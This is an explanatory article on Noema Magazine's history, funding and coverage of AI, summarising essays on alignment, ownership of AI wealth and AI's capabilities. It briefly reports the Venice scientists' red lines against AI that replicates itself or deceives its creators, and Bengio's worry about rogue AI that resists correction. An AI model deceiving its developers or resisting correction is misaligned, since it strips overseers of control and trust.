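# Noema Magazine: its founding and its editorial stance on AI

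## How Noema was founded and what it is for

Noema is a magazine of ideas that the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, has published since June 2020. It runs long essays, interviews and reported features on artificial intelligence (AI), climate, capitalism, democracy and geopolitics. Nathan Gardels, who co-founded the institute, has been editor-in-chief from the start. The first issue covered AI, two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT. Technologists, philosophers and critics of the industry have all written about AI for the magazine. They disagree with one another, and Gardels has views of his own, so the claims in an article do not necessarily reflect the magazine's editorial position.

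### The institute and its money

The Berggruen Institute dates from 2010. By its own account, Nicolas Berggruen and Gardels met that year in California with scholars, business leaders and political veterans to discuss the financial crisis, the failings of Western democracies and the rise of China. Berggruen had spent decades in private equity and property, a career he built by buying repossessed buildings in New York, according to Monocle's *US philanthropist and billionaire Nicolas Berggruen’s plans to reshape global power dynamics*. The institute now has centres in Los Angeles, Beijing and Venice and awards a $1 million prize for philosophy and culture. It also campaigns for causes including "universal basic capital", under which every citizen would own a share of the wealth that digital companies and intelligent machines generate.

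In 2016 the Berggruen Institute announced a $500 million endowment from the Nicolas Berggruen Charitable Trust, and Inside Philanthropy's *Nicolas Berggruen* puts his reported commitment at $1 billion or more. Neither sum appears in the institute's accounts. ProPublica's *Berggruen Institute* covers tax filings from 2014 to 2023, and in those years the institute never reported more than about $10.5 million in total assets. It received roughly $121 million in contributions over the same period. Most likely the trust keeps the capital and pays the institute over time, although the filing summaries name no donors. The institute has filed as a private foundation since 2019, which supports this explanation because US private foundations usually have one donor or a handful.

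Readers and advertisers provide little of Noema's funding. Contributions made up 93 per cent of the Berggruen Institute's $23.7 million revenue in 2023, and asset sales made up most of the rest. "Other income", which would probably include any subscriptions and advertising, came to $86,494. Noema can therefore ignore clicks, as few magazines can, but it depends on a patron. In 2024 the institute's revenue fell to $10.8 million against expenses of $15.3 million, according to Lucido Data's *Berggruen Institute*, and its remaining $5.9 million in assets would have covered less than five months of spending at that rate.

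### From New Perspectives Quarterly to The WorldPost

Noema's origins predate the Berggruen Institute. Gardels edited New Perspectives Quarterly, a journal of social and political thought, from its start in 1985. From 1989 he also edited Global Viewpoint, which syndicated opinion pieces to newspapers worldwide. Before that, he had advised the governor of California on economic affairs for four years, according to the institute's *Nathan Gardels*. The Democracy & Culture Foundation's *Co-Founder and Senior Advisor, Berggruen Institute* says he stopped editing the quarterly in 2014.

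That was The WorldPost, which The Huffington Post and the Berggruen Institute (2014) announced in January for a launch at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It replaced HuffPost's world section and promised both breaking news and commentary. HuffPost provided an executive editor, Peter Goodman, and an audience of 94 million unique visitors a month by its own figures, while the institute contributed its network of politicians and thinkers. Walter Isaacson, the biographer who then ran the Aspen Institute, counted Gardels's contacts from his years at the quarterly as a third network. The first editorial board included Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

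In 2018 The WorldPost moved to The Washington Post. According to the Berggruen Institute, Kathleen Miles managed daily operations from New York and Los Angeles in coordination with the newspaper's Global Opinions editors. Jackson Diehl, the newspaper's deputy editorial page editor, sat on the board. In both partnerships, a working newsroom shared responsibility for what The WorldPost published.

### The launch in June 2020

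The editors' opening letter in the first issue, the Berggruen Institute's *Noema I* (2020), presented the magazine as the institute's own publication after years of partnerships. The editors wanted more length and historical context than daily media allow, and they took the name from the ancient Greek *noēma*, "thinking" or "the object of thought". In the Berggruen Institute's *10-Year Anniversary 2010* (2020), Berggruen and Gardels called it "our own independent magazine". "Independent" here can only mean free of a newspaper partner. The institute gained control over subject, length and pace, but lost the readership of a large news site and the second opinion of editors it did not employ.

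Sources disagree on the season of the launch. The Berggruen Institute's *Kathleen Miles*, a staff biography, and a library listing of the first issue, Noema's *The Great Acceleration* (2020), both give spring 2020. The institute's website labels the same issue "Summer 2020". Early June fits both. Noema dates a collection of short comments on the pandemic, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Schmidt and others, to June 8, twelve days before the end of astronomical spring. The editors cannot have finished their letter much earlier, since it discusses the police killing of George Floyd on May 25 and the protests of "recent weeks".

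The issue's theme was the pandemic, which the editors believed would look in retrospect like a "great accelerator" that broke the world's continuity with its past. They promised to cover all the institute's concerns, including "what it means to be human in the age of AI and biotech", and to cross boundaries between disciplines and political tribes. Most of the issue was about the virus, inequality and China, with a group of essays on AI near the back.

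### What the first issue asked about AI

Noema's first issue approached AI differently from the field of AI safety, the source of the best-known long-range worries about AI in 2020. AI safety researchers work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. A central problem for them is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task, and many of the field's researchers fear that a misaligned one would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

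The anthropologist Nicole Rigillo, in *AI Must Explain Itself*, asked how people can challenge a decision when even the builders of a system cannot follow its reasoning. She went through the methods then available:

- Activation atlases, which OpenAI and Google had developed, group the artificial neurons that respond to an image. One atlas revealed that a model was telling woks from frying pans by the presence of noodles.
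- Saliency maps mark the parts of a picture that weighed most in its classification. With their help researchers found a model that took a black sheep for a cow, probably because its training data held few black sheep.
- Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change in the input that would have reversed the result, so that a rejected loan applicant learns what income would have been enough.

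Rigillo did not think explanations were enough, because their design can mislead. Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google Brain had tested this with a program that guesses what users are sketching. When it failed to recognise an avocado, some users saw avocados that it had recognised, and others saw similar shapes, such as a pear. The first group thought the program was more capable, though it had failed both groups. Rigillo therefore wanted outside auditors to check AI systems and their explanations, and legal limits until such audits existed. Her model for these limits was a Canadian directive that allows decisions without direct human involvement only in low-stakes cases.

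In *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued that philosophers should not be spending time on the debate over robot rights at all. Birhane was then a doctoral student in cognitive science, and van Dijk taught human-centred design. They argued first that humans are living bodies in constant exchange with their surroundings, while AI is a tool people think with, like a blind person's cane, so asking about its rights is a confusion. Their second argument, about power, was that if a machine can hold rights, it can also bear responsibility, which lets the company that built it escape responsibility. They contrasted the hypothetical android with a real delivery robot that in 2019 blocked a wheelchair user from getting off the road and onto the pavement.

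They also compared techno-optimists' belief in superintelligence to religious cults' belief in doomsday, arguing that forecasts of general AI had never come true. That part has aged badly, but the argument about corporate responsibility does not depend on it, and it applies more strongly to systems that act on their own than to the vacuum cleaners and doorbells the essay discusses.

In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, an interview with Gardels, the philosopher Yuk Hui questioned the idea that technology has only one direction. Other people had used the phrase "Daoist robots" as a joke, but Hui chose to take it as an invitation. He used the term "cosmotechnics" to mean that every technology reflects a view of the cosmos and of right conduct within it. He argued that the Chinese tradition united *dao* (the way) and *qi* (the tool), which shaped and restrained invention, whereas the West built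 tools to overcome nature. He opposed the single global system that he associated with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, which is supposed to culminate in the singularity, the point at which machine or enhanced intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Gardels objected that so far China's main contributions seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui answered that a better social-credit algorithm would only add to the same uniform technological culture and that he wanted a different framework for progress, though he described no machine built within one.

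Elsewhere in the issue, Allison Pugh defended "connective labor", the service work in which human relationships matter more than machines, and the British philosopher John Gray compared surveillance by Western companies with that of the Chinese state. The contributors asked about justice, culture and what people are. Rigillo, Birhane and van Dijk, and Hui did not address the technical question of how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers, and two of their three pieces treated the prospect of such a system mainly as a mistaken ideal.

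### Staff, rhythm and reach

In 2020 Berggruen was the publisher, and Gardels, Miles as executive editor and Nils Gilman as deputy editor worked under him. The magazine's staff overlaps heavily with the institute's. Gilman was also a vice president of the institute, which paid him $396,728 and Miles $242,643 in 2023. The filings list Gardels as an unpaid director. The first editorial board had seventeen members, including the novelists Orhan Pamuk and Elif Shafak, the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI. Schmidt and Omidyar, who had served on The WorldPost's board, were not members.

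Noema publishes new pieces online weekly and a themed print edition annually. *Noema Celebrates Its Fifth Anniversary* (Gardels, 2025) lists the themes after "The Great Acceleration", in order, as "Planetary Realism", "Rupture", "Passage", "Threshold" and "Paradigm Shifts". In 2025 the institute added a weekly podcast, *Futurology*. Noema's *Nathan Gardels* page lists fifteen pieces by him between July 24 and November 6, 2026.

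Noema's readership is hard to establish. Its self-description gives no circulation or traffic figures, and the large audience numbers that are quoted belong to its predecessors, such as The WorldPost's million Facebook followers. Its awards are better documented. At the Los Angeles Press Club's 2026 awards for Southern California journalism, the magazine won six first places, none for a piece on AI, and Gardels came second in one columnist category and third in another. Its only first place for an article with AI in the title went to Laura Hartenberger's "What AI Teaches Us About Good Writing" in 2024. Most of these prizes are regional, but the magazine has also had national recognition. The 2025 *Best American Science and Nature Writing* included an essay on the internet by Maria Farrell and Robin Berjon, and Noema has been a finalist several times in the American Society of Magazine Editors'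 awards for photography and illustration.

### The Silicon Valley network

In his 2025 anniversary article, Gardels claimed that Noema is one of the few platforms that explore the philosophical and social implications of AI with "its actual creators", because the magazine is in California and has a wide network in Silicon Valley.

The network is real, and much of it belongs to the institute. Its Transformations of the Human programme worked for years with engineers at companies such as Google and Facebook. Rigillo wrote as a fellow whom the programme had placed at Element AI, a company in Montreal. Tobias Rees wrote *From The Anthropocene To The Microbiocene*, another essay from the first issue, and was credited there as the programme's founding director and the holder of a professorship named after Reid Hoffman. He was also Noema's philosophy and art editor. Outside the magazine, the institute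 recruited entrepreneurs from Snap and LinkedIn to work with California's government on universal basic capital.

Such access is useful because engineers can explain what they think they are building, and an editor who knows them can press for answers that a press office would never give. It also creates conflicts of interest. A contributor from an AI company has a stake in how the public understands its products, a board member may have money in the field, and an editor whose standing depends on good relations with both has a reason to avoid offending them. Noema prints its authors' affiliations, so readers can learn of Rigillo's and Rees's positions. Its statement of purpose disclaims any "national, economic or partisan interests", but contains no rule that keeps the publisher or the board out of editorial decisions.

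Noema's articles are fairly good evidence that it is willing to criticise technology companies, and better evidence than its promises. With Hoffman on the board, the first issue carried Birhane and van Dijk's charge that big tech develops AI out of "aggressive capitalist interests" and at the expense of the vulnerable. Noema (2022) listed an essay on the exploited labour behind AI, by Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru, among its top ten articles of the year. Gardels's report of the anniversary party includes the journalist Kara Swisher's complaint that tech oligarchs answer to nobody. The editors may still have turned down a critical article for the wrong reason, but a magazine that was protecting the industry would probably not have promoted this criticism.

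Noema shows less sign of independence on the institute's own causes. In the first issue, the investor Ray Dalio and the economist Joseph Stiglitz discussed how citizens might take an ownership stake in companies rescued with public money, an idea close to universal basic capital. "Planetary Realism", the title of the second print edition, is also the founders' name for one of the institute's core ideas, and Noema routinely publishes the winning English essays from the institute's annual competition. Publishing an article against universal basic capital, or against the institute's meetings with Xi Jinping, would test Noema's independence more than publishing another attack on Google.

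## What Nathan Gardels argues about AI

Gardels doubts that anyone could align AI with human values in general, because he doubts that humans share the same values. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, published in April 2024, he wrote that people who want AI to serve humanity must first say which values it should serve, and that no idea of the good life suits all times and places. He argued that countries still hold different beliefs about what a person is, even if they are adopting the same technology. He associated Silicon Valley with the sovereign individual of the Judeo-Christian West, and China with the Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist view of a person as embedded in a community. He cited an early OpenAI mission statement that described AI as an extension of "individual human wills", and a 2023 rule from China's internet regulator that AI-generated content must embody "core socialist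 values".

Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, told Gardels that every cultural zone censors something: criticism of the Communist Party in China, speech about race and gender in the West, blasphemy in the Islamic world. On divisions within the West, Gardels quoted Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, who thought American models were spreading American values to countries such as France. Gardels concluded that alignment with "universal values" must above all mean recognising particular ones. In practice this seems to imply many models, each fitted to its region, though he did not say who would speak for a region.

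That gap matters most in the case of China. A censorship rule is evidence of what the Communist Party wants from a chatbot, and core socialist values are not Confucian, Buddhist or Daoist. Gardels admitted that he risked "reductive essentialism" for brevity, but more space would not have solved the problem, which is that treating a government's demands as its culture's values lets the censor define the culture.

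### Stuart Russell's objection

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned since the 1990s that AI is a threat as well as an opportunity, according to Air Mail. He told Gardels that the essay attacked a strawman, and Gardels published the criticism in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell knew of nobody in alignment who wanted to put a single set of values into machines. He thought trying would be dangerous, because the values are very hard to get exactly right and a mistake could be catastrophic.

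Russell blamed the word "value" for part of the confusion. In ordinary speech, values help people resolve moral dilemmas, but in economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He would therefore rather talk about preferences. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Gardels quotes at length, he proposed that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. A machine could in principle keep a separate model for every person on Earth.

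Suppose a hospital's AI system has to pass on a grave diagnosis. Some patients want to hear such news first, and others want their family to hear it first. The system estimates a 70 per cent chance that this patient wants to hear it first. Doing what she wants gains 10 points, and doing the opposite loses 20. If the system acts on its best guess, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks her beforehand, it loses 1 point for the trouble but does what she wants, and scores 9. So it asks, as it would whenever it was less than about 97 per cent sure of her preference. A system with a fixed rule of telling patients first would never ask, and would be wrong about three in ten patients like her.

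This answers much of Gardels's essay. The system doesn't need a theory of whether the individual or the family comes first, and it would treat patients in Boston and Chengdu differently if they wanted different things.

Problems arise when preferences conflict. Suppose the patient wants to keep her diagnosis private, which is worth 10 points to her, and each of her three relatives would gain 4 points from knowing. A system that adds up everyone's utility, the simple design Russell used in his reply, would tell the relatives because their combined gain of 12 exceeds her loss of 10. A system that gives the patient a veto would not tell them. More data about their preferences will not settle which rule is right, or whether her points and theirs are on the same scale.

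Russell accepted that such cases need trade-offs, and pointed out that any decision-maker, including the Berggruen Institute, would face them. As a limit, he said that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious duty to kill. Almost everyone would agree, but this is still a moral judgement that somebody has to make. Gardels was therefore right that someone must decide how to weigh one way of life against another, though wrong to suppose that alignment requires agreement on the good life.

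Gardels has a better case against AI companies than against Russell, and he found support for it two years later. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* (August 2026), he quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore on the "constitution" that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January. A small internal team wrote it, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself. Landemore also cites The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey of 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society. The models seem to favour a narrow range of the world's moral views, whatever alignment researchers intend, much as Gardels had feared.

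### The Venice statement

Later in 2024 Russell was in Venice with other leading AI scientists, at a building that belongs to the Berggruen Institute. They had come for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reported their joint statement. The scientists warned that loss of human control over advanced AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to prevent this does not yet exist. They made three recommendations:

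- **Emergency preparedness.** States should create an international body to coordinate their safety authorities and ensure that each adopts a minimum set of measures, such as registering models and setting tripwires. It could later make access to markets depend on compliance.
- **Safety assurance.** Developers should have to show their governments that a system will not cross red lines, for example by replicating itself, deceiving its creators or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Models that come close to a red line would need a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that the probability of harm is low, and monitoring would continue after release.
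- **Independent research.** States, companies and philanthropists should pay for global funds for research on safety and verification, which would eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending. Verification methods would let one country check another's claims without seeing its secrets.

Gardels printed the recommendations in full because he considered them a "first-ever consensus" between East and West, although the scientists were building on red lines they had agreed in Beijing earlier that year. He compared the meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War prepared the ground for nuclear arms control. In his view, the people who invented AI now fear it most, while money and national rivalry have given control of it to the "most ambitious and least cautious". He argued that only disinterested scientists who know the technology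 from the inside have a chance of correcting this. This claim is too strong, since governments signed the nuclear treaties and would have to carry out most of the Venice programme. Gardels was clearly endorsing the scientists' warning as well as reporting it.

Someone can deny that humanity shares a conception of the good and still want safety rules for all of humanity, if his pluralism is about how to live and not about whether to survive. People who disagree about God, family and the state can all object to an AI that deceives its makers or helps to build a weapon of mass destruction. The Venice red lines concern what a system can do, not the opinions it expresses. The scientists also allowed national safety rules to vary, as long as countries recognised one another's.

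But the Babel essay contains no such limit. Gardels quoted, with apparent sympathy, Mensch saying that he does not believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence. Mensch saw American cultural influence as the more imminent threat. The scientists in Venice expected AI to match or surpass human intelligence within decades, and many expected it much sooner.

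Gardels had made this distinction more clearly in an earlier essay, *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. He wrote that conflict with China over technology and values was unavoidable but cooperation was still essential, so the two countries needed "a partnership of rivals". The Berggruen Institute was then co-sponsoring informal talks on military AI, led by John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. The participants discussed which data and targets should be off limits and how to keep human commanders involved so that a clash would not escalate. Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons was unachievable and preferred to apply existing international law. Gardels wanted a code of conduct to prevent machines acting outside human control from drawing the two powers into a catastrophe. His concern about control therefore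 predated the Venice meeting and did not depend on shared values.

### Universal basic capital

Gardels's most detailed proposals are about who will own AI. *Universal Basic Capital*, by Berggruen and Gardels, starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality rises when the rate of return on capital (*r*) is higher than the economy's growth rate (*g*), because the wealth of people who own assets then grows faster than the incomes of people who work. They argue that AI would make this worse by moving income from workers to the owners of machines. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not change who owns assets, and the richest tenth of Americans now own 93 per cent of the country's shares. Berggruen and Gardels would rather give everyone capital at the outset, so that more people earn a return on it.

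Berggruen and Gardels' favourite model is Australia's superannuation system, which has invested compulsory retirement contributions since 1992 and now holds nearly $4.2 trillion. Those contributions depend on employment, though, which AI threatens. About half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, so they conclude that governments would have to put in the first money. One option is a 1 per cent tax on the Californian revenue that large companies earn from data-dependent business. Consultants estimated that it would have raised $434 million a year on 2021 figures, which is only about $14 for each adult in the state. Berggruen and Gardels expect it would raise much more today.

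In *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, published in late 2025, Gardels suggested an annual levy of perhaps 1 per cent of the market value of the big technology companies, payable in shares. It would fund the investment accounts that Congress had just created for American children, which start with $1,000 from the government. He argued that because the shares would go to individuals and the state would only collect them, the plan is not socialist and "makes everyone a capitalist".

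The accounts would not replace a wage. At 7 per cent a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by the time a child is eighteen, and Gardels says the accounts are no silver bullet. Equal rates of return also do not close the gap between rich and poor, since $1 million growing at 7 per cent stays a thousand times larger than $1,000 growing at the same rate. The levy would narrow the gap by taking shares from their present owners every year, which is redistribution, even if Gardels calls the policy "pre-distribution". The policy differs from a basic income because people would receive an asset they could keep, which would gain value if AI made companies richer.

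In May 2026 Gardels found support in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which deals with human dignity and justice in the age of AI. He wrote in *Pope Leo* that the encyclical articulates the idea of universal basic capital, but the passages he quotes only partly support this. The Pope wants growth to be inclusive "from the outset", but the measures he names are taxation, social protection and industrial policy. Gardels also had a stake in this reading, since the institute had presented its own proposal at a Vatican academy the previous October.

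### A new Axial Age

Gardels thinks AI may be bringing about a new Axial Age. The philosopher Karl Jaspers gave that name to the period, roughly 800 to 200 BCE, when Confucianism, Buddhism, Greek philosophy and the Hebrew prophets appeared in different parts of the world. In *Introducing Noema Issue VII*, published on August 21, 2026, Gardels follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in attributing much of the first Axial Age to writing. Once people could store thoughts in texts, they could step back from the stories of their own tribe and develop ethical systems meant for everyone.

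Gardels argues that computation would now play the role writing once did. In the full introduction, also available as the Berggruen Institute's *Noema VII* (2026), he explains that computer models let people see the Earth as one self-regulating system on which they depend. This knowledge could reconnect them with nature, from which the first Axial Age had separated them, and the planet's stability could become "the new universal ground of the sacred".

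The causal claim is doubtful. Well before generative AI, climate scientists had established, mostly with physics-based models, that humans were warming the planet, and no common ethic has followed. Gardels concedes that the current mood is against him but says that an axial change always emerges in opposition to the existing order, a claim that makes his theory very hard to refute.

He had raised the idea eighteen months earlier in an interview with Tobias Rees, *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*. Gardels asked whether AI's new "symbolic competence" would bring about a "New AIxial Age". Rees thought that with luck it might, but he doubted AI had symbolic competence in the classical sense, because deep learning discovers patterns in data and does not work from stored symbols. Gardels kept the phrase almost unchanged in 2026.

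Gardels's 2026 hope for a universal ethos also fits badly with his 2024 Babel essay, where he argued that human nature resists every attempt to turn the many into one. He could reply that the biosphere is a better basis for agreement than any one culture's idea of the good life, because every culture depends on it. But whether a stable planet is sacred, and what people should give up for it, are also questions of value.

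Gardels also warns in the introduction that the technology that might save the biosphere could end humanity's role as a "self-directing participant" in evolution. He cites the scientist James Lovelock's vision of a totalitarian "wasp hive" organised by a superior intelligence, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that lesser intelligences have rarely escaped domination by greater ones. Noema's unsigned newsletter *What Might The Next Axial Age Look Like?* (2026) had already complained in June of the acceleration towards superintelligence "with few guardrails in place". However, the threat to human survival that Gardels names in the introduction is climate change. His fear about AI is that humans will stop directing their own lives, which would also be an existential risk by the usual definition if it were permanent. He hopes that humans will secure a place for themselves, but he offers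 no remedy as specific as the Venice audits and thresholds.

### Asking the public

Much of what Gardels wrote about AI in 2025 and 2026 applies ideas the institute already held. In *Introducing The Futurology Podcast*, he lists the institute's core themes as planetary realism, pre-distribution of wealth and "participation without populism". The Axial Age essay falls under the first theme, and his writing on universal basic capital falls under the second. The third has led him to a new answer to the question he asked in 2024 about whose values AI should follow.

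In his column of August 14, 2026, Gardels backs Landemore's plan for a three-stage worldwide consultation on AI. AI companies would first use their models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, and the answers would produce a draft. The companies could break the results down by region to keep disagreements visible. Participants would then debate the draft with one another online. Finally, citizens' assemblies in every country would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft. If AI advances too fast for the later stages, there would at least be a draft. Gardels himself argues that the public should have a say in how companies use the algorithms because the public's information feeds them.

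This brings him closer to Russell, since both want to find out what people prefer instead of assuming it. But Landemore's participants would argue, and perhaps change their minds, before anyone added up their answers. They could also debate how to weigh conflicting preferences, which Russell's learning machine cannot infer from the preferences alone.

There is still little evidence that the plan would work. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up principles from the views of about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But the experiment involved only Americans, so it did not test whether Americans and Chinese would agree on a text. The plan is conceivable because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI have enormous audiences, but none of them is officially available in mainland China. Unless Chinese companies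 joined in, with Beijing's permission, the consultation would leave out most of the people Gardels used as his main example of different values.

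## The technologists, philosophers and critics it publishes on AI

The technologists Noema publishes argue mostly about how intelligent AI already is, while the philosophers and industry critics argue mostly about whether its intelligence is the main thing to worry about. Several of these philosophers and critics think fear of superhuman machines distracts people from harm that is already happening.

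### Two views of language models

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Norvig, who used to direct research there, is now at Stanford. They admitted that the models invented citations and got simple sums wrong, but they compared the models to ENIAC, built in 1945. It was slow and unreliable too, yet people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many kinds of task. Earlier AI systems did one job, such as Deep Blue's chess playing, whereas a language model can discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages and pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.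 They considered this last ability especially significant because it lets a model do things its designers never planned.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divided their critics into two kinds. A prescriptive critic insists that an intelligent system must be built in a certain way, for instance with explicit logical symbols. They rejected this, arguing that a good test should be enough, and that people should improve the test if it isn't. An empirical critic predicts that a method will fail, and is wrong if it succeeds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom they had criticised by name, replied within days. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), he placed their essay in a tradition of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently thought computer vision would take a summer to solve.

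Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also doubted that superintelligent abilities would emerge suddenly, arguing that apparent leaps can come from how researchers mark tests. Suppose a model must give five-digit answers, and its errors are independent. If it gets half the digits right, about 3 per cent of its whole answers will be right (0.5⁵). If it gets 90 per cent of the digits right, 59 per cent will be. Marking only whole answers can therefore make steady progress on digits look like a leap. This is a good reason to distrust charts with sudden jumps, but it is less reassuring than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested. To break into a computer network, for example, an attacker needs every step to work, so a gradual gain in skill can still cause an abrupt change in what a system can do.

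Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun had taken nearly the opposite view in *AI and the limits of language*, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Browning was a researcher at New York University working on the philosophy of AI, and LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. They argued that language compresses knowledge and loses much of it. Words describe objects and their relations well, but they describe irregular shapes or a surfer's movements poorly. People can still communicate in words because they share an understanding of the world from living in it. A model that learns by guessing hidden words therefore gains a real but shallow understanding, like that of a student who has picked up the jargon. Browning and LeCun did not object to calling such a model intelligent, but they thought a system trained only on language would fall far short of human intelligence,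 however long it was trained.

Browning and LeCun's examples are now out of date. In 2022 they wrote that language models could remember roughly a paragraph, and could explain long division but not do it. By 2024 commercial models could take in several long novels at once. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later models have solved open problems in mathematics. Models have learned much more from text than Browning and LeCun expected, but their general claim is harder to test because the leading models now also train on images and sound, and by trial and error.

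Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim of AI competence to information tasks that people can pose in words, so a model's inability to surf does not refute it. In *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* (2026), Ben Bariach, who works on AI safety and governance in industry and at Oxford, described a different approach called world models, which simulate how an environment behaves. A robot could practise pressing sushi thousands of times in simulation before it touched any rice. Bariach wrote in January that plentiful digital data made it feasible to train agents for digital tasks, but that physical tasks remained harder.

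LeCun still argues that large language models are not the future of AI, as he did in an April lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Four academics at the University of California San Diego have argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, according to the university's Erika Johnson. Both sides have a financial interest in the argument. Google sells language models, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) identifies LeCun as the current executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company developing world models.

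### Shannon Vallor and Yoshua Bengio

Shannon Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, accepts in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that a machine can be faster or more accurate than a person, but denies that this makes it superhuman. At a machine learning conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. His answer, reprinted in Naavi's *The AI Technology Page*, was to ask why, if the brain is a machine, a silicon machine couldn't perform any of the computations that a brain does.

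Vallor thought this answer was a symptom of the problem. Researchers used to define AGI as the equal of a human mind, including self-awareness, but OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Once intelligence means producing what the market will pay for, a machine that produces more than a person is by definition more intelligent, and wisdom, courage and playfulness no longer count. Bengio's own definition, outperforming humans on "a vast array of tasks", does not mention money, but she thought it had the same fault. Colossus, a British computer of the Second World War, already beat people at breaking a code, and Bengio's definition only adds more tasks. Vallor fears that people who accept such definitions will come to see themselves as task machines and give up decisions they ought to make.

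Vallor is right that the word "superhuman" misleads, but Bengio could replace it with "better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking" and keep his warning while answering most of her objection. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written in June 2023, he was concerned with rogue AI, a system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions and resists correction. He asked experts to judge several statements about how such a catastrophe might happen. The first was that within ten years people would know how to build a superhuman system at a price a midsize company could afford. That is a claim about ability and cost, and a system that feels nothing could still outwit the people trying to switch it off. Vallor agreed with Bengio that powerful AI is dangerous in defence and critical infrastructure and that it urgently needs better governance. However, she described those systems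 as "unpredictable and unreliable", so the danger she had in mind comes largely from their incompetence, while Bengio is more afraid of what a highly capable system could do.

Vallor also states as fact that AI has no inner experience. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine, and wanted to keep it separate from intelligence. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, won the Berggruen Institute's 2025 essay prize in English and argues that consciousness is more probably a property of life than of computation. AI's progress since 2024 does little to settle that dispute. It also does little to weaken Vallor's case, which never depended on what AI could do and so cannot show that machines will remain under control.

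### The critics of the industry

*The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2022 essay by Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru, is about the workers who are left out of talk about thinking machines. Williams had driven deliveries for Amazon, Miceli had studied data workers in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina, and Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team. Their history of modern AI begins with cheap labour. In 2009 Jia Deng and his collaborators released ImageNet, then the largest collection of labelled pictures. They could afford to make it because Amazon's Mechanical Turk let them divide the labelling among huge numbers of workers for as little as a few cents a task. Three years later a neural network won a contest built on ImageNet, and companies have wanted labelled data ever since.

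According to the article, some of these workers earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. In Kenya, content moderators at Sama, a contractor for Meta, had 50 seconds to judge a video, however long or disturbing it was. An app checked that drivers had fastened their seat belts, but fastening them properly up to 300 times a day, at five seconds each time, would have taken 25 minutes they could not spare. Williams and many other drivers therefore buckled the belts behind their backs. Amazon's drivers suffered 18.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2021, up nearly 40 per cent in a year.

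Williams and colleagues wanted AI ethics researchers to help workers organise across borders and pay grades. Engineers are hard to replace, so they can speak up for contractors who would lose their jobs if they complained. Williams and colleagues thought companies feared this alliance more than anything, and gave the example of Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers who had led climate protests at Amazon. The company disciplined them for the protests, but fired them only after their group invited office staff to hear warehouse workers talk about conditions in the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal.

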